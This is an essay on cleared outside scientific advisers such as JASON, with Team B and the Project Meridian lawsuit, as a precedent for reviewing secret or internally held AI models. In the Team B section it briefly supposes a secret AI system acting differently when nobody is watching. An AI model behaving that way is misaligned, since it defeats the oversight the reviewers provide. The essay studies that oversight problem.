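# Cleared outside scientific advisers such as JASON as a precedent for reviewing secret AI

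## What cleared outside advisers are and why secret AI raises the question

Cleared outside advisers are experts from outside government who hold security clearances, so officials can show them secret programmes and ask whether the science is sound. The United States has used them since the 1940s, mainly for weapons and intelligence. The best known group is JASON, a few dozen scientists, mostly academics, who choose their own members and do technical studies for federal agencies.

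Secret research, such as work on a warhead, needs cleared outside advisers because it is not open to the strangers who look for mistakes in published work. In *JASON past, present, and future*, the science writer Ann Finkbeiner (2011) reported that JASON's members see themselves as useful because classified work cannot be sent out for peer review and is done by small, isolated groups of government scientists, so it may lose touch with reality.

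JASON's members have an interest in thinking so, but a Pentagon task force had reached much the same view decades earlier. In 1970 a group led by the physicist Frederick Seitz, which included the bomb designer Edward Teller, warned that classifying technical information could "easily do far more harm than good by stifling critical discussion and review". The Federation of American Scientists' *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy* includes this passage and the group's estimate that the government would benefit from classifying perhaps 90 per cent less. The task force thought that the country might gain more than it lost from complete openness, but set the idea aside as impractical for the time being, which left the problem of who would check secret work.

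Scientists who do secret work still have some peers. *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes how scientists and managers at the US national laboratories built a classified community with its own conferences, publications and interlocking committees. Such a community can catch errors in calculations, but it is probably worse at noticing assumptions that all its members share, or at announcing that a programme that employs many of them will not work.

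Rank makes this harder still. The physicist Frank von Hippel (1981) described a senior company analyst who was advised, shortly before his dismissal, that people who do well wait until their superiors express a view and then contribute something in support of it. Von Hippel thought that analyses written under those conditions often contain errors a child could point out, and he used three case histories to argue that outside review of policy analysis is necessary, feasible and able to change decisions. This kind of deference also occurs without secrecy, but secrecy removes the usual remedy, which is for someone outside the organization to read the analysis and object.

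### Classification, clearance and need-to-know

Classifying a document means marking it as one whose disclosure would damage national security. The United States has three main levels of classification: confidential, secret and top secret. A clearance is the government's judgement, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with material up to a given level. Even a cleared person gets only the secrets that a particular task requires, under a rule called need-to-know.

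All JASON members hold top-secret clearances, according to Finkbeiner. In WJCT's 2019 public-radio story *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*, the JASON member Russell Hemley said these clearances let the group work on any problem. But a clearance only makes members eligible to see secret documents, and someone must still decide which documents a given study requires. This matters for outside review because the person deciding often works for the agency whose programme is being reviewed.

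The historian Peter Galison, in *Removing Knowledge*, dates the modern secrecy system to the Second World War and traces it partly to scientists' self-censorship. He counts trade secrets, along with state and military secrets, as part of its background. Trade secrets and government secrets still differ in ways that matter for AI. A company protects its secrets through contracts and trade-secret law, without official classification or clearances, so it can bring in an outside reviewer as soon as the reviewer signs a confidentiality agreement. It can also usually refuse a review unless a law requires one. A government agency has less freedom to refuse, because a legislature that funds a secret programme can order a review of it.

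"Secret AI" here means an AI system or project whose existence, abilities or test results are hidden from the public, either because a state has classified them or because a company keeps them confidential. The question has become pressing because *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios story based on more than two dozen sources, reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones and that people in and around the companies are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Internal use also keeps a model away from the outside researchers who look for faults in released systems.

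### How JASON began

JASON grew out of the alarm that followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. The Princeton physicists John Wheeler and Eugene Wigner and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proposed a full-time defence laboratory. Some younger physicists, including Marvin Goldberger, Kenneth Watson and Keith Brueckner, wanted instead to advise the government while keeping their university posts.

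In *Interview of David Katcher*, the historian Finn Aaserud (1986) discussed this history with JASON's first executive secretary. Aaserud believed the laboratory failed partly because nobody wanted to run it. Katcher found this plausible, since scientists of that standing would not have left their research for a couple of years and could only be recruited part-time. Katcher arrived after the decision to go ahead with JASON, so he is a better source on its early operation than on its origins.

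In January 1960 about 20 physicists, most of them theorists, formed JASON. Mildred Goldberger, Marvin's wife, took the name from the Greek myth. Charles Townes gave the group a home at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that worked for the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) funded the group. Katcher recalled having to fend off officials who disliked a group that chose its own members and who wanted fixed terms and a rotating membership.

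The founders got their autonomy from people they knew well. In his review of Finkbeiner's book *The Jasons*, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky (2006) writes that the people who filled both JASON and the research agencies had been colleagues on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Panofsky, a member from 1965, meant it as praise when he called JASON's people outsiders who operate on the inside, but the phrase could also describe the risk of such close ties.

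JASON has never had its own budget. The agency that commissions a study, called the sponsor, pays for it and owns the report. The money passes through the contract home, a government office whose contract allows JASON to be paid. Other agencies order their studies through this office. A non-profit host handles travel, security and accounts. The first host was the Institute for Defense Analyses, followed by SRI International and now the MITRE Corporation.

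### Other kinds of adviser

Most scientists who advise the Pentagon sit on boards that the Pentagon appoints, and Finkbeiner noted that many of them come from the defence industry. These boards fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which requires balanced membership and open meetings. Secrecy removes much of that openness. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) announced a three-day session in May at Huntsville, Alabama, on the future status of a missile test site in the Pacific. The department closed all three days to the public, saying that the classified material could not reasonably be separated from the rest. Members of the public could still submit written statements.

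A president or a department sets up a one-off panel for a single purpose, and the panel disbands afterwards. Katcher's examples were the Gaither and Draper reports of the 1950s, for which presidential commissions examined the country's defences. Members of such panels need not worry about the next contract, but they leave with what they have learned, whereas JASON members can stay for as long as they like. In 2011 Gerald Joyce, who was about to become JASON's head, had been a member for 14 years, still less than the median length of service. Katcher also contrasted the panels' set purpose with the early JASON's freedom to choose its own problems, but that difference had narrowed by 2011, when sponsors were bringing JASON specific questions.

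Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are permanent bodies with full-time staff, run by non-profit organisations under special conflict-of-interest rules. MITRE (2026), which runs several, describes itself as free of commercial conflicts of interest. This is fair in that MITRE has no weapons to sell, but it depends for its work on the government it advises, and so may still have a reason to please that government.

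The National Academy of Sciences elects its own members, as JASON does, and its reports carry great authority. But it prefers unclassified studies, does no research of its own for them and can take years to finish one. Small academic groups such as Britain's Blackett Group, which advises the Ministry of Defence, are closer to JASON in size and speed. However, the Blackett Group's sponsor created it and helps choose its members, who typically leave after a few years. Finkbeiner, who made this comparison in 2011, plainly admires JASON, but the features she picks out are matters of fact. JASON is unusual in combining self-selection, long service and routine access to secrets.

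### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

We can judge how free reviewers are by asking who picks them, who sets the question, what they may see, who may read the result, and who can end the body they serve on. Knowing whether that body is called a "board", "panel" or "center" helps less.

A recent JASON study illustrates each of them. It concerns whether plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, deteriorate with age. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains US warheads, is spending heavily to make new pits.

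JASON picked the reviewers, as it always does, but Congress set the question. In an appropriations act for 2024, Congress ordered a study of the state and likely results of research into how long plutonium pits last. It did not ask whether the country should build new pit factories, and JASON does not advise on policy. Whoever words the task therefore decides part of what the answer can be used for.

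The summary of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) lists the sources behind its findings: information from NNSA's own laboratories, a military requirements document, and reports by NNSA's advisory committee. All of these came from inside the nuclear weapons establishment. This is hard to avoid, since nobody else has old weapons plutonium to measure, but it means the reviewers could check the laboratories' reasoning more easily than their data. Apparently aware of this problem, JASON asked for rigorous external peer review of some of the statistical analyses before anyone relies on them for major decisions.

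JASON finished its study in March 2026. The summary contains nothing classified, but its cover restricted it to NNSA and its contractors. The copy available on 15 July had both pages of text blacked out. On 7 August NNSA released the text (Liang, 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*), but it continued to withhold the full report. In *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists accuses NNSA of trying to hide the summary from the public. The group opposes the new factories, but the blacked-out pages lend its accusation some support.

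Those who can end an advisory body may be far removed from those who commission it. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that the Pentagon moved to end JASON's contract in 2019 and that Congress rejected the move. No similar intervention saved the Defense Science Board, under which Seitz's task force had worked. The War Department (2026) announced that in January 2026 the secretary approved merging it with a second board into a new one, to end what the department called indecisive, overlapping groups.

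### Capture and independent challenge

A reviewer is captured when it serves the interests of the body it reviews. Capture can result from money, the way members are chosen, dependence on the reviewed body for information, or a shared outlook. Panofsky illustrates the last of these with an old joke about three people sent to the guillotine. The blade sticks for the first two, and they go free. The third, a physicist, looks up and offers to explain what is wrong with the machine. He offers because he likes fixing things, not because anyone has bribed him, and Panofsky thought the likeness to JASON's work "may not be too remote".

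Independent challenge is a review in which the reviewers can reach a finding the sponsor does not want, state it, and deliver it to someone with the power to act. Reviewers may reach such a finding but fail to get it to anyone who can act on it.

Agreement with a sponsor does not prove that reviewers have been captured, because sponsors are sometimes right. Better evidence of capture would be that reviewers knew of a serious fault and left it out of their report, or never asked for the data that would have exposed it. A harsh verdict does not prove independence either. Sponsors gave Finkbeiner the hypothetical case of an agency director who has a technology that does not work, suspects that his own advisory board is too polite to tell him so, and turns to JASON, which harshly criticizes the technology. JASON's bluntness is useful to the director, but he half expected the answer and wanted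 to hear it from someone else. A stricter test of independence is whether reviewers report findings that the office paying them does not want.

Evidence of that kind is scarce. Aftergood (2006), in *The Secret History of the JASONs*, observed that JASON's influence is hard to assess because the group does not publicise its membership, closes its meetings and issues mostly classified reports. JASON also does not formally track what happens to its studies. The publicly known cases are those that somebody leaked, declassified or fought over, and they may not be typical.

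In its plutonium study, JASON found that the pits are ageing slowly and that the changes seen so far do not call present weapons performance into question. Liang thinks this may complicate NNSA's case for hurrying into large-scale production. Yet JASON also told NNSA to establish production capabilities that may be needed later. In 2019 it had written a two-page assessment calling for pit production to resume "expeditiously", which NNSA used in part to justify its plans. Judging by the summary, JASON could reach and state a finding that its sponsor had reason to dislike. The redacted summary does not show who in Congress could read the full report, so it is unclear whether JASON's finding reached them.

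## Who chooses the reviewers

The Pentagon continued to choose the members of its own advisory boards in 2026. Smith (2026), in *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members*, reported that the Department of the Air Force had appointed 14 people to its board. Two months later, Seck (2026), in *Hegseth to chair Pentagon’s new Homeland Defense advisory board*, reported on a panel chaired by the defence secretary, whom it advises. A sponsor that picks its reviewers can largely determine their conclusions before the review begins. JASON avoids this by picking its own members, but that creates other problems.

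### How JASON finds and keeps its members

According to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022), JASON's founders invited only high-level physicists they knew, and about 80 per cent accepted. Seven of the first members, roughly a third, later won Nobel prizes.

JASON's method of choosing members has changed little. People can join only if they are invited by its management, which appoints itself. The physicist Roy Schwitters, a member since 1995, said in Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002) that members must be distinguished in their research and able to get security clearances. The government can therefore keep someone out of JASON by denying a clearance, but it cannot use that power to choose members.

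All JASON members in 2002 were tenured professors at major research universities, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002). Tenure protects their jobs if their advice displeases the Pentagon.

Members meet for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California. JASON paid them $850 a day in 2004, and Finkbeiner reported that they could have made ten times more consulting for industry. They come because they admire one another, enjoy learning new subjects together and care about the country's security. Few can depend on JASON for a living, which helps their independence but also makes it hard for JASON to keep them. Some come for only four days a week or skip a summer.

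According to Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, JASON members serve no fixed term, but the management can ask them to leave. At 65 they become senior advisers, a less active role.

That last rule may explain why sources disagree about JASON's size. In 2002 Physics Today put it first at 40 to 50 members and then at about 50. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported that Finkbeiner interviewed 36 members for her book, "roughly half of the membership", which implies about 70. By 2011 Finkbeiner put it at 30 to 40. JASON may have shrunk, but a count that includes senior advisers will also be higher than a count of active members.

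### A closed circle

People who recruit from among those they know tend to choose people like themselves. JASON took roughly a decade to start admitting non-physicists. By the early 1970s its parent agency had branched out into materials and computer science, and JASON followed, after what Finkbeiner calls "some acrimony". By the end of the 1980s it had mathematicians, engineers, astronomers and oceanographers. Biologists joined in the 1990s, and JASON ran training sessions where physicists learned to sequence DNA. In 2002, 19 of its roughly 50 members came from outside physics, and by 2011 half did.

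The timing suggests that JASON broadened its expertise mainly because its customers' problems changed. In 2011 its incoming head, the biochemist Gerald Joyce, planned to list the members' expertise as keywords and ask regular sponsors which ones they needed most. This would let sponsors say what kinds of knowledge they wanted without naming the people who should supply it. Joyce also planned to tell sponsors that JASON did not think it could usefully do social science, although some of them had asked for help in understanding insurgents and terrorists.

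JASON was even slower to admit women. The astronomer Claire Max became the first in the early 1980s, according to UC Santa Cruz (2021), more than 20 years after the group began. Women made up 10 per cent of the members in 2002 and the same share, three or four people, in 2011. Self-selection was not the only cause, since physics departments had few women to recruit, and giving up six weeks every summer is hard on anyone with a family. But nobody outside JASON had the power to make it search harder for women.

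This is unfair, and it is also a practical weakness, because professors who have known one another for 15 years can share a mistaken assumption without noticing it, just as the government scientists they review can.

### The break with DARPA

In late 2001 DARPA, JASON's main patron for four decades, told the group to admit three people: two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON's members discussed the candidates, decided they fell short of the group's standards and refused. DARPA pointed out that it supplied nearly half of JASON's budget and that other agencies' money also reached JASON through its contract. JASON could admit the three or lose the contract. It refused again, and DARPA cancelled the contract.

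DARPA contributed $1.5 million a year, and the Department of Energy and other agencies contributed another $2.25 million, according to Dyson and colleagues. The dispute therefore threatened to close the group.

A DARPA spokesperson said that JASON was too heavily weighted towards physics and could not adjust its priorities to the world after the cold war. "That's nonsense," Schwitters told Physics Today, pointing to the biologists, chemists, computer scientists and engineers JASON had recruited. About three in five members were still physicists, however, which gives DARPA's complaint some support. But if DARPA had only wanted a wider range of science, it could have asked JASON to recruit more biologists and let JASON choose them.

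Several JASON members believed that DARPA really wanted some control over the group's agenda. DARPA declined to discuss the membership dispute, so this account of its motives comes only from JASON's side, but it fits how the agency was changing. Tony Tether, who became director in June 2001, recalled in the DARPA interview *Dr. Tony Tether* that he took control of funds from the agency's office heads and moved it to his own office. A director who managed that way might well have disliked paying for a group whose members he could not choose.

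JASON had supporters elsewhere in the Pentagon and in Congress. Calls and emails circulated in the Pentagon, and the defence secretary's office asked the office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, which oversees DARPA, whether JASON was worth keeping. On 27 March 2002, Representative Rush Holt wrote to the leaders of two House committees to ask for money to reinstate the group. In the letter, which the American Institute of Physics reproduces, he argued that JASON's autonomy depended on letting current members select new ones. On 10 May JASON signed a $3.3 million contract with the Director's office. The summer session went ahead as usual, with about 15 studies.

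Finkbeiner concludes that a government should want an adviser "independent enough to divorce you". JASON showed that it would rather lose its contract than its right to choose its members. But it survived losing the contract because it had several other customers, allies in Congress and a 42-year reputation, and because someone senior to DARPA was willing to sponsor it. A new group with one sponsor would probably have had to accept DARPA's three candidates or close. Even with its advantages, JASON was not secure, and the Pentagon tried to drop it again in 2019.

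The Federation of American Scientists (2020) argued that because JASON selects its own members, officials cannot skew its studies by appointing political allies or people with doubtful qualifications. It said the Trump administration had recently appointed such people to the Defense Business Board. It added that selecting its own members did not guarantee that JASON would be right. Officials who appoint advisers can usually remove them too, and many advisers have been removed since 2025.

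### Team B

In 1976 the US government let a group of outsiders examine secret intelligence on Soviet nuclear forces and argue with the analysts who had written the official assessment. The people who arranged this already thought the analysts were wrong, and they helped choose the outsiders.

The assessment was a National Intelligence Estimate, which the intelligence agencies wrote each year for the president. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members included Edward Teller, believed these estimates understated Soviet progress. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) gives the history. In August 1975 the board's chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the board off by suggesting it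 first examine an estimate then under way. The board did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. George Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed.

Fandom's *Team B* counts 16 outside experts in three panels. One studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, another the accuracy of Soviet intercontinental missiles, and the third Soviet strategic policy and objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the third panel, which became the famous one. Its first meeting, on 18 August, included Paul Wolfowitz and two generals, Daniel Graham and John Vogt. The minutes, CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), record that Pipes also hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, a former official who had warned about Soviet power since the early cold war.

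The panels and the government's analysts worked from the same secret data and wrote their drafts separately, with only occasional contact. They then met for three formal confrontations. The Senate committee found that the two technical panels had a real exchange with the analysts and contributed constructively. The argument over objectives went worse. The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to debate eminent and articulate opponents, and Pipes's panel spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although it had agreed to produce alternatives to the 1976 estimate.

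The wording of the task also favoured one answer. The panel's report, reprinted in part in NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), describes its mandate as finding out "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimate held. Nobody set up a panel to make the case that they were less ambitious. The Senate committee concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome on Soviet objectives. Senator Gary Hart went further, calling the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to force a bleaker estimate.

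Some of Team B's forecasts were specific enough to check. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the true figure was about 235. In 1989 an internal CIA review found that the agency's own estimates since 1974 had overstated how quickly Soviet strategic forces would modernise. On that question at least, Team B wanted more alarming estimates when the official ones were already too alarming.

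Those numbers make the case for Team B look weaker than it was. Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that the committee had judged the procedure while refusing to say who was right about the Soviet Union. He pointed to a run of mistakes in earlier estimates, in which analysts had predicted first that the Soviet Union would not try to match the number of American missiles, then that it was unlikely to exceed that number by much, and then that it would not seek decisive superiority. CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a later history of the agency's Soviet analysis, supports one of Team B's complaints, that analysts put nearly all their effort into measuring what Soviet forces could do and mostly made assumptions about Soviet strategy instead of studying it.

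Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the selection of the panel, arguing that it made sense to pick people who disagreed with the estimates if the aim was to find out why those estimates had gone wrong. He added that those who dislike a panel's findings will always call it unrepresentative. Historians still disagree about the result. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes a later defender as saying that the CIA "conceded all essential points on Soviet nuclear war strategy" when the two sides debated in 1976.

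Moynihan's argument works for a red team, a group told to attack a system or an argument to find its weaknesses. Red teams need people who expect to find something wrong. But readers of a red team's report should know that it presents one side's case, and someone without a stake should weigh it against the other side. Team B gave the CIA a real challenge, but it gave the advisory board the harsher view of the Soviet Union that the board had wanted for at least a year.

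The same board helped select all three panels, yet only one caused this much trouble. Measurements can settle disputes about missile accuracy, but they are much less help in judging a government's intentions, so panel members' existing views count for more. If reviewers of a secret AI system have to judge what it is likely to do when nobody is watching, their task may be closer to the one Pipes had, and it will matter more who picks them.

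### Project Meridian and the balance rule

FACA, the 1972 law on advisory committees, limits how officials may fill a panel. An agency that sets up a committee with members from outside government must give it a charter with a defined purpose, announce its meetings, and open them and its records to the public unless it can justify closing them. The membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents and the functions it performs. The agency must also take steps to keep its own officials and special interests from inappropriately influencing the advice. But the agency still chooses the members, and FACA exempts the CIA's committees, so it would not have stopped Team B.

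A lawsuit over a Pentagon panel is now testing these rules. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare and the weapons it will require. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Project Meridian* that the panel had 120 days to finish. Its leaders are Newt Gingrich, the former House speaker; Elon Musk of SpaceX; and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril. Musk's and Luckey's companies sell to the Pentagon. The panel first met on the day of the announcement, in a closed meeting.

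Three watchdog groups, CREW, Public Citizen and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), sued the Pentagon on 2 November over its Project Meridian advisory panel. Their *Complaint* (2026) argues that the panel has no charter, excludes the public and includes nobody to raise the risks and costs of relying on AI in war. By the groups' count, 19 of the 21 members work in the private sector (Obis, *Pentagon Sued Over Its Project Meridian Advisory Committee*, 2026). SpaceX has received more than $8 billion in defence contracts in 2026, and Luckey's company has secured about $25 billion. POGO asked for a seat on the panel and got no reply. In mid-November the groups asked the court to halt the panel and preserve its records (POGO, *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders*, 2026).

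The public has heard the Pentagon's answer mainly from its opponents. Scott Amey, POGO's general counsel, told Obis that the department and MITRE, the non-profit that manages the panel, were trying to present the panel as something like a contractor carrying out a study. Amey thinks Hegseth's memo describing the panel's work contradicts this. A reasonable argument for inviting such people is that they know what their technology can do. Anyone who wants to review advanced AI will face the same difficulty, since many of the best-informed people work for the companies that build it.

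JASON also advises the Pentagon through a contract that MITRE manages, and this has let it choose its own members. If the contractor argument succeeds, the same kind of contract would instead let the Pentagon choose Project Meridian's members and avoid the duty to balance them. JASON might also do poorly under the balance rule, because nearly all its members are science professors, but few professors stand to gain billions of dollars from the weapons they recommend.

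## From the question to the report

JASON chooses its own members, but it has less control over its questions and over who reads its answers.

### A study's year

An agency orders a study by adding a task order, a small contract for one piece of work, to JASON's standing contract, according to an official quoted in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019).

First the agency and JASON have to agree on what to ask. Finkbeiner reported that a question must be well defined, specific, answerable and useful, and that JASON's managers work with the sponsor to find one. A 2016 study for the Department of Agriculture began with a broad goal. The department surveys farmers every month to forecast the country's harvests, and busy farmers have become harder to reach. Debra Peters, an adviser in the office of the department's chief scientist, told Ramirez that she wanted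 a monitoring system for the whole continent that relied less on asking people. One narrower question for JASON was how far satellite images could replace surveys and field visits, since an image can show that a field is cultivated but not whether it holds peas or strawberries.

The fullest public description of what happens next is Seymour Deitchman's *An Insider's Account*, which covers JASON's study of the Vietnam War in the summer of 1966. Deitchman worked with the group that year as a staff member of its host, the Institute for Defense Analyses, but he warned that he was relying on memories nearly 40 years old. By his account, JASON's members discussed possible topics in February and March, after the Pentagon briefed them on its main problems. In late April or early May they met at a girls' school in Massachusetts to plan the work. From early July they spent about six weeks in an empty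 dormitory at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

On the last day each team presented its findings to all the others, so colleagues who had worked on different problems could find mistakes before any official heard the results. Finkbeiner thinks much of JASON's value comes from long arguments among its members, and one member told her that the work "can't be done casually". But the critics all belonged to the same closed group as the people they were criticising.

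The members briefed an assistant secretary of defence about a week later, and then the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, around the start of September. Written reports can take longer. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports* includes a summer 2011 study of solar storms and the power grid that JASON finished that November, and a study of drag on ships that is numbered for 2001 but dated May 2003.

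The cycle is broadly unchanged. A 2026 contract notice on HigherGov, a website that tracks federal contracts, requires the contractor to host at least four JASON meetings a year, prepare proposals for research that agencies want, and coordinate a final report for each sponsor.

JASON's studies are small. In 2019, according to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, about 40 members produced 12 to 15 reports a year at a total cost of about $7 million, or roughly half a million dollars a report. If every member had attended for the full six weeks, each report would have taken about four person-months of summer work. Some reviews cost far less. Peter Zimmerman, a former State Department official, paid JASON $20,000 to examine a proposed "hafnium bomb". Members earned $850 a day in 2004, or about $25,000 for a six-week summer of five-day weeks.

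Finkbeiner reported in 2011 that half to three-quarters of JASON's studies were classified. The Federation of American Scientists, whose list runs to January 2022, puts the classified share at about half. The two estimates are too close to show that the share changed.

### What JASON does not do

JASON answers technical questions with equations and arguments from basic science, and it does not advise on policy. This approach works best when physics alone can settle the question. In 2008 intelligence staff asked JASON whether high-frequency gravitational waves could threaten national security. It concluded that the proposed uses were "fundamentally wrong" and that there could be no threat. In 2004 JASON looked for changes to naval sonar signals that would stop whales from beaching. It recommended none, reporting that nobody yet understood how the sonar harmed the whales well enough to design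 such a change.

Keeping out of policy makes it harder for officials to dismiss JASON's findings as political. It also lets the sponsor get a judgement on whether a weapon would work without inviting one on whether anybody should build it. But JASON does not always keep out of policy. In 2012 it concluded that one type of superconducting computer "should not be pursued", and in its 2019 letter on plutonium it called for the government to resume making pits. Both are recommendations about how to spend public money, even if the reasons for them are technical.

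JASON also depends on its sponsors for data. In 1966 its members had clearances but still had to ask the Pentagon to authorise briefings. One team that summer tried to assess whether bombing and attrition were defeating North Vietnam, but the figures for enemy casualties and infiltration were too uncertain to tell. The members could tell the Pentagon that its figures were poor, but they could not go to Vietnam to collect better ones. Deitchman recalled that John McNaughton, the assistant secretary who heard the briefing, was unhappy that JASON had failed to prove he had a winning strategy, and did not conclude that he should rethink it.

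Reviewers of secret AI would probably face this second kind of problem more often than the gravitational-wave kind. They cannot work out from first principles how a particular system will behave, so they need its owner to provide test results or let them run their own tests.

### Where questions come from

Agencies pose most of the questions, but Congress can order an agency to commission a study it might not have wanted. Congress did this for the 2010 study of missile defence and the recent one on plutonium. Defense Daily's *House Panel's NNSA Funding Bill Tees Up More Work for JASON* describes a 2020 spending proposal to make the nuclear agency order at least one more study, and perhaps two. Finkbeiner reported that Congress occasionally goes further and forbids new money for a programme until JASON has reviewed it. Even when Congress requires a review, the agency supplies the documents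 and receives the report.

Members can also start a study themselves. In 2020, according to the Federation's list, JASON "charged itself" with examining how universities could safely reopen their laboratories during the COVID-19 pandemic. That study required no access to secrets. For a study of a secret programme, an official must authorise the briefings and, under the task-order system, an official must normally pay for the work too.

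Money was less of an obstacle in the 1960s, when ARPA gave JASON a block of funding each year and the members chose which topics to spend it on. They had to tell the Pentagon what they were working on, but Deitchman never knew the Pentagon to turn a topic down. This freedom made possible the best-known study that JASON's members started themselves.

### The 1967 study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam

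In the spring of 1966 some JASON members heard a senior military officer with access to President Johnson remark at a party that it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to time". Dyson (2003), in *What is JASON?*, recalled that they could not tell whether he was joking and decided to do a study in case he was not. Freeman Dyson wrote the study with the physicists Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright and the chemist Robert Gomer.

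Deitchman remembered the origin a little differently. He thought the nuclear study was one of three that JASON discussed with McNamara that spring, and that McNamara or McNaughton might have raised the idea. He had heard military planners say that "a few nukes" would close the mountain passes through which North Vietnam sent supplies into Laos. He agreed with an interviewer's suggestion that the scientists' wish to do the study had met a need in McNamara's office. So JASON's members probably started the study with the consent of someone who could have stopped it.

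In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967) asked what would happen if the United States used nuclear weapons against military targets in the war zone while trying to spare civilians. They left out attacks on cities, partly to avoid political and moral judgements. The four men spent three person-months on the work and called almost all their conclusions tentative.

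They first supposed that only the United States would use nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes could quickly have disabled North Vietnam's ten working airfields and could have destroyed bridges more reliably than ordinary bombs did, but soldiers were much harder to hit. War games had produced a figure of about 100 enemy casualties per strike by assuming large forces fighting in the open. The actual enemy moved in small groups under forest cover, and the main difficulty was finding them. In one army exercise, a search aircraft flew eight sorties over an area with mock targets and found none, even though they included a tank company and an artillery battery, which are far easier to see than a few men under trees.

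Supply routes were the other main target. A RAND Corporation study had implied that one nuclear weapon was equivalent to about 12 ordinary bombing sorties, so Dyson and his co-authors calculated that replacing the existing air campaign against North Vietnam's supply lines would take about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year. The United States could also block trails by knocking down forest, but "a tree can only be blown down once". They guessed that one man could clear ten feet of trail a day, so after a strike with several hundred large weapons, 50,000 men could reopen a substantial fraction of the trails in a month or two. The fallen trunks would shelter people from the next strike.

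The second half of the study examined what could happen if the Soviet Union or China gave nuclear weapons to America's opponents in Vietnam. American forces were concentrated in 14 bases, with about 70 target areas full of troops, aircraft and supplies. A coordinated attack that hit all 70 areas with about 100 ten-kiloton weapons, each somewhat less powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, could essentially destroy the American ability to fight in Vietnam. Dyson and his colleagues thought a few scattered attacks were more likely, but expected even those to cause very high casualties. Supplying the weapons would have used only a small part of the Soviet stockpile of nuclear material, but seemed well beyond China's means at the time.

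The study's argument rests on comparing its two halves. The United States had little to gain from starting a nuclear exchange in Vietnam because its enemy offered few good targets, and much to lose because its own forces offered many. Despite its stated limits, the study also included a short political section, which concluded that the political effects of using the weapons first would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic", even if nobody retaliated.

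Weinberg wrote in *What is JASON?* that he and some of his colleagues had been appalled by the idea of using nuclear weapons, and that they left ethics out of the study because it would have cast doubt on their impartiality. He maintained that they did the analysis honestly, but admitted that the conclusions were much what they had expected and that he would not have helped write the study otherwise. Anyone who distrusts Team B because its members knew what they wanted to find should have some of the same doubts about this study. But a reader with a clearance could check its targets, distances and weapon numbers, which is harder to do with a claim about Soviet intentions.

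Few people could read the study for the next 35 years. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, requested it in July 1998, and the Pentagon released it in December 2002 with some passages deleted. Kucia reports in *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam* that it became public on 9 March 2003. Dyson agreed that the deleted details, mostly about the weapons' size and performance, should stay secret. But the study's title had leaked long before its release, and it made Dyson and his co-authors look like advocates of nuclear war. They could not defend themselves by explaining what they had written, and Dyson recalled in *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam* that the leak had unpleasant repercussions among friends in France and Italy.

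It is unclear whether the study kept nuclear weapons out of the war. When Deitchman returned to the Pentagon in the autumn of 1966, he heard no more talk of using them and inferred that McNamara had read the study and ended the discussion. Levi also wrote in *JASON's Tactical Lessons* that officials shelved the option after the study, but acknowledged that nobody knows how seriously they had considered it.

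The evidence for this is weak. Deitchman attended the meeting with McNamara but could not remember any discussion of nuclear weapons. McNamara had already read the report on the summer's work and mainly wanted to talk about a proposed sensor barrier against infiltration. Harold Lewis, then JASON's chair, said the nuclear study had been no big deal. Harold Brown, who had run Pentagon research until about that time, did not recall a briefing on it. Dyson remembered no official reaction, and Weinberg never learned whether the study had any effect.

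Talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam did not stop for good. In February 1968, with American marines under siege at Khe Sanh, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for planners to look at nuclear options. The study began by noting wide agreement, among military experts as well as the public, that nuclear weapons would not be worth their political cost in Vietnam. McNamara may well have found the study useful in arguing with people who disagreed, but he probably did not need it to make up his mind.

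### Who owns the answer

Once JASON delivers a report, the sponsor decides what happens to it. The sponsor may keep a report from the public because it is classified, but can also withhold one that contains no secrets.

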